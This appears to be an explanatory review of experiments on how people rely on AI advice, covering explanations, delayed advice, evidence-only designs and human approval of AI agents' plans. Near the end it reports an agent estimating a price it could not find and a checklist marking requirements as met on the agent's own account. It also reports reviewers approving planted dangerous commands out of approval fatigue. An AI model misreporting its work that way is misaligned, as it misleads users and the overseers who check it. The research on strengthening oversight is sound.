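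| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 60% |
| Explanation that half the people use to check | 90% | 30% |
| Explanation that only persuades | 85% | 70% |

People can accept right advice more often whether an explanation leads them to check the advice or simply persuades them. Wrong advice separates the two accounts, because people should accept it less often if they are checking and more often if the explanation persuades them. (If people already accepted all the right advice, checking would change only how often they accept wrong advice.) In signal detection terms, checking raises sensitivity, from about 0.6 to 1.8 in this example, while persuasion mostly makes people more willing to accept advice.

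Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which one is at work. When there are only two possible answers, an explanation changes accuracy by

P × rise in right advice accepted − (1 − P) × rise in wrong advice accepted

where P is the aid's accuracy. With the persuasive explanation in the table, this is 5P − 10(1 − P), which is positive whenever the aid is right more than 67% of the time. People who follow a good aid more blindly will get more cases right.

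In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier experiments in which explanations had improved people's accuracy and found that the AI was usually far more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI 75%. With a gap that large, anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their accuracy, which probably explains some of the early enthusiasm for explanations.

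### Explanations that raised agreement

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations with an AI about as accurate as its users. Online participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 law school admission questions. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that had most influenced the AI or a phrase that one of the researchers had picked. For the admission questions, it was a short written argument.

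None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing people only the AI's answer and confidence. With the beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time without highlights and 88% with them.

With the beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as the persuasion account predicts. These opposite changes aren't visible in the averages. With the book reviews, however, the highlights improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who learned from the feedback after each review to rely on the AI less. The AI made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews and seven in the admission questions, so one or two unusually convincing examples could have changed the results considerably.

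A prep book supplied the explanations for right answers, and one of the researchers wrote those for wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length. This made the test hard because participants couldn't spot a wrong answer by its clumsy explanation. They had to find the flaw in the logic, which answering the question already required.

Bansal and colleagues coded participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. Of the roughly 330 people who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them. Only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% mentioned using the highlights to skim.

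In a pilot with the beer reviews, wrong advice did less harm when the display highlighted the evidence for both answers. A reader who might have stopped at a highlighted cheerful opening could also see a highlighted complaint at the end. But people were also less accurate when the AI was right. In the main experiment, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of highlighting.

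### Explanations that made checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people in such experiments were making a reasonable choice when they accepted the AI's answer. Reading an argument about an admission question takes about as much effort as answering the question. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will do neither.

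Five studies with 731 online participants used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which could be reached. A simulated AI named the right exit about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn path did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Checking whether a drawn path crosses a wall is much faster than solving a maze of that size.

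The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. Another group got the same path in words (such as "left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong exits than people with the drawn path, and about as many as people with no explanation. In a follow-up with 15 participants, the part of the path beyond the wall was drawn in blue, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. With so few people and only a few wrong exits each, the true rate of accepting wrong exits could still be several percent.

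Incentives had an effect too. Checking pays when

chance that the advice is wrong × value of catching the mistake > cost of checking

In one study, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, reliably checking its answer is worth an average of ten cents at the higher bonus and a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

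People also skip explanations for reasons other than effort. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes a study by Alex Chan in which people making loan decisions wanted the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations when their financial incentives conflicted with fairness. Shortening an explanation won't get someone to read it if they would rather not know why the AI rejects an applicant.

The maze studies show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Every right answer came with a valid path, and every wrong answer came with a visible violation of the rules. Real systems can give a sound explanation for a wrong answer or a muddled explanation for a right one.

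### What makes an answer verifiable

Fok and Weld (2023) generalized this in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations help people and AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. On this view, it matters little whether an explanation describes how the AI really reached its answer. For example, a path through a maze proves that the exit can be reached, even if the AI found the exit another way.

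Highlighted words usually don't show whether an AI's recommendation is correct. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are indeed positive, but the reader can't tell whether the label is right without reading the rest. Highlighting works much better when the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the AI marks "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, because those words are enough to verify the answer.

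Even an aid that is usually wrong can be useful if people can check its answers. Suppose a person who can name 80% of a set of images herself gets an aid that names only 10% correctly. If she can tell at a glance when the aid is right, she can accept those answers and work out the rest herself, for an accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%. If she cannot check the aid's answers, she should ignore them.

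Many explanations only partly help a person check the AI's answer. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, its argument fails, but its answer may still be right. An explanation can also expose a mistake without confirming a correct answer, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer and marks a spot outside the lung. The person also has to know enough to recognize the problem.

Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that in five of these, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In each of the five, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24, and the explanations may have added nothing in those three, because people did as well when they saw just the AI's answer and its confidence.

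The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. At least one of the five, the trivia experiment, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, whose team included Fok and Weld, had listed it among those where people with the AI did not outperform the AI alone, and noted that the original paper didn't report the AI's exact accuracy on the questions used. The claim is best treated as a plausible hypothesis that the maze studies support directly and the table supports loosely.

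### Predicted outcomes as reasons

Some aids explain a recommendation by predicting the outcome of each choice. For example, an AI might recommend refusing a loan and show the lender a predicted loss of $900 from lending and no gain or loss from refusing. This looks more useful than a highlighted word, since it covers both options and concerns what the lender cares about.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study with 121 lay people. Each decided on 12 real loan applications with help from an AI that was correct on eight of them. One group saw only the AI's recommendation, a second also saw the predicted outcomes, and a third saw how much weight the AI gave to each fact about the borrower, such as income or credit score.

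People followed wrong advice 62.0% of the time with no explanation, 62.5% with the weights and 70.9% with the predicted outcomes. They also followed right advice slightly more often with the predicted outcomes (83.8%) than with no explanation (about 80%). Persuasion would increase agreement with both kinds of advice, as happened here, although the difference for wrong advice could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Accuracy was about 66% in all three groups. Right recommendations were twice as common as wrong ones, so the small gain from following more right advice roughly canceled the larger loss from following more wrong advice.

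Most of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI predicted a loss. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to fear a loss more than they value an equal gain.

A predicted loss of $900 also gives the lender no independent way to check the recommendation, because the same model produces both. If the model misjudges the borrower, both will be wrong. Similarly, the pilots who compared the computer's route with the forecast it had used could not detect an error in the forecast that way.

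### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, so these justifications should persuade people more than they help them check the answer. Two experiments compared the same kind of advice with and without such a justification.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among 11 investment products. Each then saw either an aggressive AI-generated portfolio, with 30% in a single very risky product, or a cautious one, and could revise their choice. Half the participants also saw a short paragraph about how the portfolio balanced higher returns against stability.

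Because participants were randomly assigned to see one of two portfolios, the researchers could measure how much of the difference between the portfolios carried over into people's final choices. This share would be 100% if everyone copied the advice and 0% if everyone ignored it. It was 32% without the written reasons and 41% with them. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.179), and the data are consistent with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 22 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the reasons persuaded anyone, but it doesn't rule out a sizable effect.

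The experiment also can't show whether the explanation persuaded participants or helped them check the recommendation, because a pension portfolio has no single right answer. Participants could still be wrong about how the portfolios compared, though. After the task, 27% believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, which was true for only 3%. A paragraph about balance doesn't correct that belief, but showing the expected return and risk of the two portfolios side by side might have.

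In the second experiment, reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 72 experts and 156 other volunteers to screen 48 proposals for the next round of a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. Some worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw both the recommendation and GPT-4's written reasons for it.

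The technology consultancy Okoone, summarizing the research, reports an overall acceptance rate of 67%. It also reports that agreement with the AI was about 75% among people who saw its recommendations, with or without reasons, and 54% among people who never saw them. So more than half of the decisions would have matched the AI's without the advice, which added about 21 percentage points. The 67% is close to the average of the three groups, so it may include people who had no advice to accept.

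Lane and colleagues separated objective criteria, which a screener can check against facts in the proposal, from subjective ones, which call for judgment. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds, people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with written reasons, but the reasons made no significant difference on objective grounds. Experts and non-experts responded alike.

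This fits the two accounts well. A screener can check a factual objection against the proposal, but the proposal doesn't settle whether an idea is promising enough, so a well-written argument can sway the decision. Records of mouse clicks are also consistent with this. People who clicked more on the AI's objective objections overruled them more often, especially when the objections came with reasons. But people chose how much to click, and those who already doubted the AI may have looked harder.

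*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the study, analyzes 3,002 decisions and reports that both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, but that written reasons did not improve quality further. The reasons also appeared to lead people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. Okoone reports that quality was judged against the assessments of four experts, so it measures agreement with them rather than real-world success.

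DHInsights (2026) reports that explanations also sometimes did more harm than good in a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin lesions with various kinds of AI help. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an experiment with 160 people, incorrect explanations lowered performance during the task and left people with faulty strategies afterward.

### Where each effect is likely

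People are most likely to check a recommendation when the answer depends on something they can inspect and the explanation leads them to it faster than they could find it themselves. A radiologist can compare a written argument with the scan, which may partly explain why step-by-step reasoning helped in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. For the man with chest pain, an explanation listing his age, type of pain and ECG change wouldn't help the physician much, because a patient with a torn aorta could have all three. A mark showing where the tear is visible on a scan would give the physician something to inspect.

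Persuasion is more likely when the answer is a forecast or a matter of taste. An explanation cannot let a judge verify that a defendant will miss a court date, but it can let her verify the facts behind the score. If the Kentucky tool had shown that seven of a man's 13 points came from a pending case, a judge who knew that the case had been dismissed could have discounted them. This kind of checking catches errors in the record but not in the prediction.

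Recommendations are especially hard to verify from an explanation when the question is which option is best, because a good argument for one option doesn't show that the others are worse. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a maze that has three reachable exits, where the task is to find the nearest. A path to the recommended exit proves only that the exit can be reached. They expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, since the person could then compare their lengths. None of these experiments tested this, and the contrastive explanations in the exercise experiment were not a substitute because they always argued for the AI's choice. Most advice about treatments, routes and investments concerns which option is best, so an explanation that people can check would often have to include the evidence for the alternatives.

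## Asking for a human judgment before or instead of giving advice

A person who reads a recommendation and its reasons still starts from the recommendation. A designer can avoid this by having the person judge first, or by never showing a recommendation. For the physician treating the man with chest pain, there are three main designs:

- The aid delays its answer. She types a diagnosis before "heart attack" appears, waits 30 seconds for it, or presses a button if she wants to see it.
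- The aid shows evidence without an answer. She selects "torn aorta" and sees which findings count for and against it, then does the same for other conditions.
- The aid comments on her plan. She writes that she intends to give a clot-dissolving drug and explains why. A language model inserts a remark into her text, for example that the drug could kill the patient if the pain comes from the aorta.

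### Delaying the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. The technique comes from medicine, where it takes forms such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. The study's 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each, and replaced it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor.

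For each meal, a simulated AI picked an ingredient to replace and listed four possible replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity of each. It picked the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. When it picked the wrong one, all four replacements were for that ingredient, so no option on the menu corrected the mistake.

Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately, and others worked without AI. A third group saw the advice after one of three kinds of delay: answering first and then revising, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking to see it. Each person tried two designs.

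| | No AI | Immediate advice | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |

Delaying the AI's advice reduced overreliance, but participants still did much worse than people without AI on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, which canceled most of the gain on the meals it got wrong. The three forms of delay did not differ significantly.

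Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Although people found the delayed designs more complex, their average trust and wish to use the system were not significantly lower. The trade-off is inferred from a correlation in which people who trusted or liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong. Perhaps they disliked it because they had noticed its mistakes.

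The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, delay raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among people with a low need, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, so the evidence is mixed on whether delay mainly helps people who like to think.

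### Later tests of delay

Recent results are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), questions about the assumptions behind an AI's plan for a writing task reduced overreliance without increasing mental effort.

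*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was correct on 92.5% of the pairs. None of the designs that delayed the AI's advice significantly changed overall accuracy compared with showing it immediately.

In the first experiment, 80 people could request the AI's answer, and did so for 27% of the face pairs. They followed it more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer but could request a rating of how similar the faces were. They followed the AI less often when they had asked for the rating. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked for an answer when they were undecided and for a rating when they already doubted the AI's answer.

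The third experiment had 86 participants. In one design they decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The results in the table are shares of all decisions.

| | Immediate advice | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the AI's mistake independently, so saw no advice | | 1.9% |
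| Correct decisions | 92.3% | 93.2% |

These figures imply that people contradicted by the AI switched in about 59% of cases when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. They distinguished right from wrong advice much better than people in the hotel-review experiment, who kept right and wrong first answers about equally often.

People were wrong on about 38% of the face pairs the AI got wrong when they saw its advice only after disagreeing with it, and 28% when they saw it immediately. Overreliance was lower when advice came only after disagreement (0.9%, compared with 2.1%), but the 0.9% leaves out the 1.9% of decisions in which people made the AI's mistake on their own. The 2.1% probably includes many mistakes that people would have made without advice. The AI was wrong about only nine pairs in this experiment, so a different set of faces could change the result.

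### Attachment to a first answer

Answering first protects people from anchoring on the AI, but they can anchor on their own answer instead. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from an AI's. Participants adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had the least confidence in their own and 36% when they had the most. This pattern remained after adjustment for whether the person and the AI were correct, so differences in accuracy don't fully explain it.

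Asking people for their own judgment first doesn't remove the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI's estimate, and then gave a final one. They gave their own first estimate only slightly more weight than the AI's. They moved toward the AI's estimate whether or not this improved their own, and they seemed to anchor on it more strongly under time pressure.

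Time pressure also affects which order works better. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, describes earlier experiments in which hurried participants tended to stay with whatever came first, their own decision or the AI's recommendation. One experiment suggested that hurried people are more accurate for the time they take when the advice comes first. An emergency physician who must diagnose at once may therefore lose more from delayed advice than a radiologist who has more time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, where physicians worked through written cases, the order made little difference to their total scores.

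### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller objects that cognitive forcing still centers on the machine's decision, because the explanations cover only that decision. He proposes evaluative AI, also called hypothesis-driven support, which can point out the most likely options but doesn't recommend one. The person chooses which options to examine, and the system shows the evidence for and against each.

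This resembles an option menu with reasons attached, except that the reasons include objections. It is close to the last section's suggestion for questions about which option is best.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system for judging whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price. It calculated how strongly each feature of the house counted for or against a price level:

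weight of evidence = log (share of houses at this price level with the feature ÷ share of all other houses with it)

If 40% of high-priced houses have top-quality construction, compared with 10% of other houses, that feature's weight for "high" is log 4, or about 1.4 with natural logarithms. If 10% of high-priced houses lack air conditioning, compared with 30% of others, the lack of air conditioning has a weight of log ⅓, or about −1.1. A house with top-quality construction but no air conditioning then has a total of 0.3, which slightly favors "high". A single recommendation of "high" would not show how closely balanced the evidence is.

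The 302 online participants each judged the price level of 12 houses. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the answer. A third group saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels, but not the answer.

| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence for all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
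| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The group with evidence for all options also had the best Brier score, which rewards people for being confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. This group took no longer than the others.

The main weakness is that the model was wrong about half the houses. Evidence for all options reduced overreliance by 21 percentage points and increased underreliance by 7, which is a net benefit when right and wrong advice are equally common. But if people responded the same way to a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, the losses would outweigh the gains, even if everyone who avoided a wrong answer found the right one. The experiment also had no unaided group, so it can't show how often people would have agreed with the model without seeing evidence.

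Evidence can also mislead people, because hiding a model's recommendation doesn't remove the model's errors from the evidence. For one house, the evidence favored "medium" when the right answer was "high", and every participant chose "medium".

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. 375 people in Germany read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated how likely each was to earn more than the median income. Brier scores measure the accuracy of such estimates. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

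| Group | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence shown automatically | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Evaluative AI came last, though the differences between the groups could be due to chance. With only four cases per person, the scores are noisy.

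Kornowicz's result may conflict with Le's partly because people had to click to see the evidence, and only 63% opened all of it in every round. Letting people decide what to look at followed Miller's proposal more closely, but it also allowed them to skip the evidence entirely. The AI was also not much better than the participants, so they had less to gain from it.

### Equal accuracy with different errors

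Average accuracy can hide changes in the kinds of mistakes people make. Benk and Miller tested this with 290 people, who judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups, so the researchers looked at the criterion, which measures how much evidence people want before they answer "yes".

| Group | Criterion compared with no AI |
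|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools to explore evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (could be due to chance) |

All three groups with a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than participants without one. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias and conclude that designs without a recommendation avoid it. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but they did not differ in how much evidence they required to accept a theme.

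The second part of that conclusion is uncertain. The −0.09 is about halfway between no shift and the shift from a plain recommendation, so we can't really tell from this experiment whether withholding the recommendation prevented the shift or only reduced it.

Whether a lower criterion is worse depends on the task. People without AI had a criterion of about 1.16, meaning they were very reluctant to say "yes". If their sensitivity (d') was 1, for example, they would spot only about 25% of real themes and wrongly accept 5% of false ones. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise these rates to 37% and 9%. A detective who might accuse an innocent person could reject that trade-off, but a physician screening for torn aortas would probably welcome it.

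People spent longer on each puzzle when they explored the evidence without a recommendation (48.5 seconds) than when they saw only a recommendation (28.9 seconds).

### Comments on a person's own plan

In both approaches, people do much of their thinking without help or with standardized evidence. A language model can instead respond to the person's own reasoning. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants for investing in funds that hold many companies' shares. When the person pressed a button, RecommendAI suggested which funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI asked the person to write a plan with reasons, then returned the text with comments in bold. It might point out that two funds overlapped.

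The 21 participants, most of them experienced with such funds, built a portfolio alone and then revised it once with each assistant.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.6 min | 17.5 min |
| Mental effort (0 to 100) | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |

Nearly all of ExtendAI's extra time went into writing the plan, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Portfolios became slightly more international with ExtendAI, but the difference was small compared with the variation between participants. Reicherts and colleagues report no significance tests, which is reasonable with so few people. Eleven participants preferred RecommendAI, and ten preferred ExtendAI even though it made them think more.

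With RecommendAI, 45% of trades matched its suggestions, while with ExtendAI, 23% of trades were not in the person's original plan. We can't tell from these figures which assistant had more influence, because the 45% includes trades people would have made anyway, while the 23% includes only changes to their plans.

The study's interviews showed that people who were still making up their minds got more from ExtendAI's comments than those who had already worked out a detailed plan. The latter often read the comments as approval, and one admitted to treating contrary remarks as noise. Writing out a plan may therefore make people think harder but also become more attached to the plan. Asking for a rough plan and commenting early might avoid some of this attachment, but the experiment allowed only one round of comments.

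### Helping pilots before the emergency

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested another way to support a person's own judgment. Their 32 professional pilots used a flight simulator and had to choose an alternate airport in three emergencies. Every pilot had a table of nearby airports with weather, runways and fuel. There were eight pilots in each of four groups:

- the table alone
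- recommendations, which marked up to three airports and ranked the rest once an emergency began
- continuous support, which highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but recommended none
- continuous support during normal flight, and recommendations in an emergency

In the third emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system's top recommendation was Hanover, which looked good but would soon fill up with other diverted flights. The system didn't take traffic into account. With the table alone, one pilot chose Hanover without considering the traffic. Six did so with recommendations, four with continuous support and three with the combination.

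Only the difference between six and one was statistically significant. As in the 1994 flight-planning experiment, the groups were too small to show that one kind of support was safer than another. But the result suggests that a menu of up to three airports can mislead pilots when its top item is poor. Three pilots in that group set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options, and two of them were the only pilots who thought of the traffic.

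Continuous support made no recommendations, but it could still steer pilots through what its designers chose to highlight. It marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was a better choice than Hanover. Pilots knew the runways were safe, but some found the red hard to ignore.

Independent judgment did not slow the pilots down. After an engine failure, those with continuous support decided 99 seconds faster on average than those with the table alone. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with the combination decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations only, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Many pilots with the combination had already picked an airport in case of an urgent problem, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. Those who saw only the recommendation had to check it from scratch.

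Preparing in advance lets people think while they have time, unlike making them wait during an emergency. It works only if they can prepare for the right problem. Pilots who had planned for an urgent landing found that preparation of little use when Hamburg closed and they had plenty of time. A physician often can't prepare at all before a patient arrives.

### Learning and skill loss

A design that makes little difference to decisions made with the aid could still matter if it changes what people can do without it. Kornowicz and Le both describe a 2022 study in which Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina gave people an explanation without a recommendation. People made better decisions and learned more, perhaps because they had to work out the answer from the information, a step they could skip when they were shown a recommendation.

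However, leaving out the answer doesn't always help. In Le's experiment, people who saw evidence for a hidden answer rejected right answers more often than the other groups, and their Brier score was no better than with a recommendation. They often ignored the evidence because they couldn't tell which price it supported. Le and colleagues suggest that the link between explanation and answer was easier to see in the 2022 study.

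Benk and Miller found that all groups got better at telling real themes from false ones, and that people who explored evidence without a recommendation improved most. This is only a hint of better learning, because the groups' overall sensitivity didn't differ significantly. Hiding the recommendation isn't the only way to help people learn, since people in the exercise experiment described earlier learned more when they saw a popular choice next to the AI's recommendation.

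There is less evidence about skill loss, where people get worse at something they could already do. Kornowicz found that 92% of people without AI mentioned specific facts, such as age or education, when they explained their estimates, compared with 51% to 66% of those with AI. People who rely on the AI may practice less, but mentioning fewer facts in one short session doesn't necessarily mean they have lost any ability.

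Losing skill could also make people worse at catching the AI's errors. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less than other radiologists. If today's trainees always see an answer first, they may never develop that partial protection. Testing this would take months or years and require randomly assigning trainees to see the aid's answer immediately, after giving their own, or not at all, and then testing everyone without the aid.

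## Presenting AI-drafted plans for human approval

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks through other software, such as a web browser or a database. Many agents draft a plan and wait for a person to approve it before acting. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the scale covered a single decision, and a plan can contain dozens of them.

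People accept flawed plans about as readily as they accept wrong diagnoses and poor routes, so the earlier evidence on accepting bad advice applies here too. The evidence on menus applies less well, because one system usually writes all the plans on a menu and there may be no agreed right answer among them.

### Right for one person and wrong for another

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a school trip. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and gives a price that would be correct if they did, so the teacher has to pay a surcharge at the door.

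Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, saw similar problems with a real agent. Twelve employees of a large technology company asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts the agent had estimated a child's price it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three people who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, using the average, the highest or the weekend price.

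People may also change their aims once they see what is possible. In a small study in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), participants chose between a plan that met a fictional traveler's request and one that broke it. They chose the second plan in 14 of 20 cases when it offered something else the traveler cared about, but in only 4 of 20 when it offered something the traveler didn't care about. A planner that strictly followed the request would not have shown them the second plan, even when they preferred it.

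Overreliance is hard to measure when whether a plan is wrong depends on what the person wants. Most experiments with agents avoid this problem by using tasks with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence on how people choose between competing aims.

### Long plans and hidden flaws

Small error rates add up in a long plan. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, the whole plan has only a 67% chance of being right.

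*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people notice flawed plans. Its 248 online participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. The agent's original plans for three of the tasks were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and some in each half could correct the agent's actions as it carried them out.

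On average, 87% of people who couldn't edit the plans trusted them, whether the plans were good or flawed. Depending on the task and group, the share ranged from 79% to 97% for flawed plans and from 81% to 97% for good ones.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, because a plan could fall short of the researchers' standard and still work. For example, the agent paid a credit card bill correctly 78% of the time when it followed an imperfect plan without human help. The currency task is a clearer case of misplaced trust, because the unedited plan always failed. One step combined two transactions, but the agent could perform only one action per step. Even so, 80–89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it.

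Editing raised the success rate in the currency task from zero to 10–13%. But it lowered the average quality of the plans in four of the other five tasks, including all three where the original plan was good. In a task about setting alarms, the success rate fell from 89–95% to 75–82%.

A good plan could also fail when the agent carried it out. For a trip to Japan, the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. The result was right 3–6% of the time when participants couldn't correct the agent's actions and 22–23% of the time when they could. Current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, but that doesn't show that people have become better at noticing the remaining mistakes.

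Asking people about a plan's assumptions may not help much, so the benefit mentioned in the last section is doubtful. In the writing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, 214 people reviewed AI plans, some with planted errors such as steps in the wrong order. Questions about assumptions significantly reduced overreliance compared with "what if" questions, but not compared with no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked questions about assumptions to less accurate feedback than no questions.

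How an interface summarizes an agent's work may matter more. In a second study of the web-browsing agent, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge finished results. They recognized 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong result often said the process looked reasonable. But each display came with different tasks, which could explain part of the gap.

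A third study, with 12 new people, compared an improved version of the list with the agent's ordinary record. People found errors faster with the list, but their accuracy was similar (77% against 73%). When they accepted a wrong result, they were more confident with the list (4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale). The check marks beside the requirements followed the agent's own account, so a requirement could get a green mark even if the agent hadn't met it.

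*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined where people's checks fail. Its 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they left unfixed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

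Participants did some extra checking in 65 of these 71 failures, but only 35 included a test that targeted a relevant risk and produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would.

### Repeated approvals

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests to perform a single action but reject 39% of plans. The high rejection rate suggests that many users read the plans. But these figures don't show how well users judge actions or plans, because most of the actions are probably safe, and a user may reject a sound plan because reading it gave her a better idea.

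Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment and planted a clearly dangerous command in one permission request per session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls this loss of attention approval fatigue.

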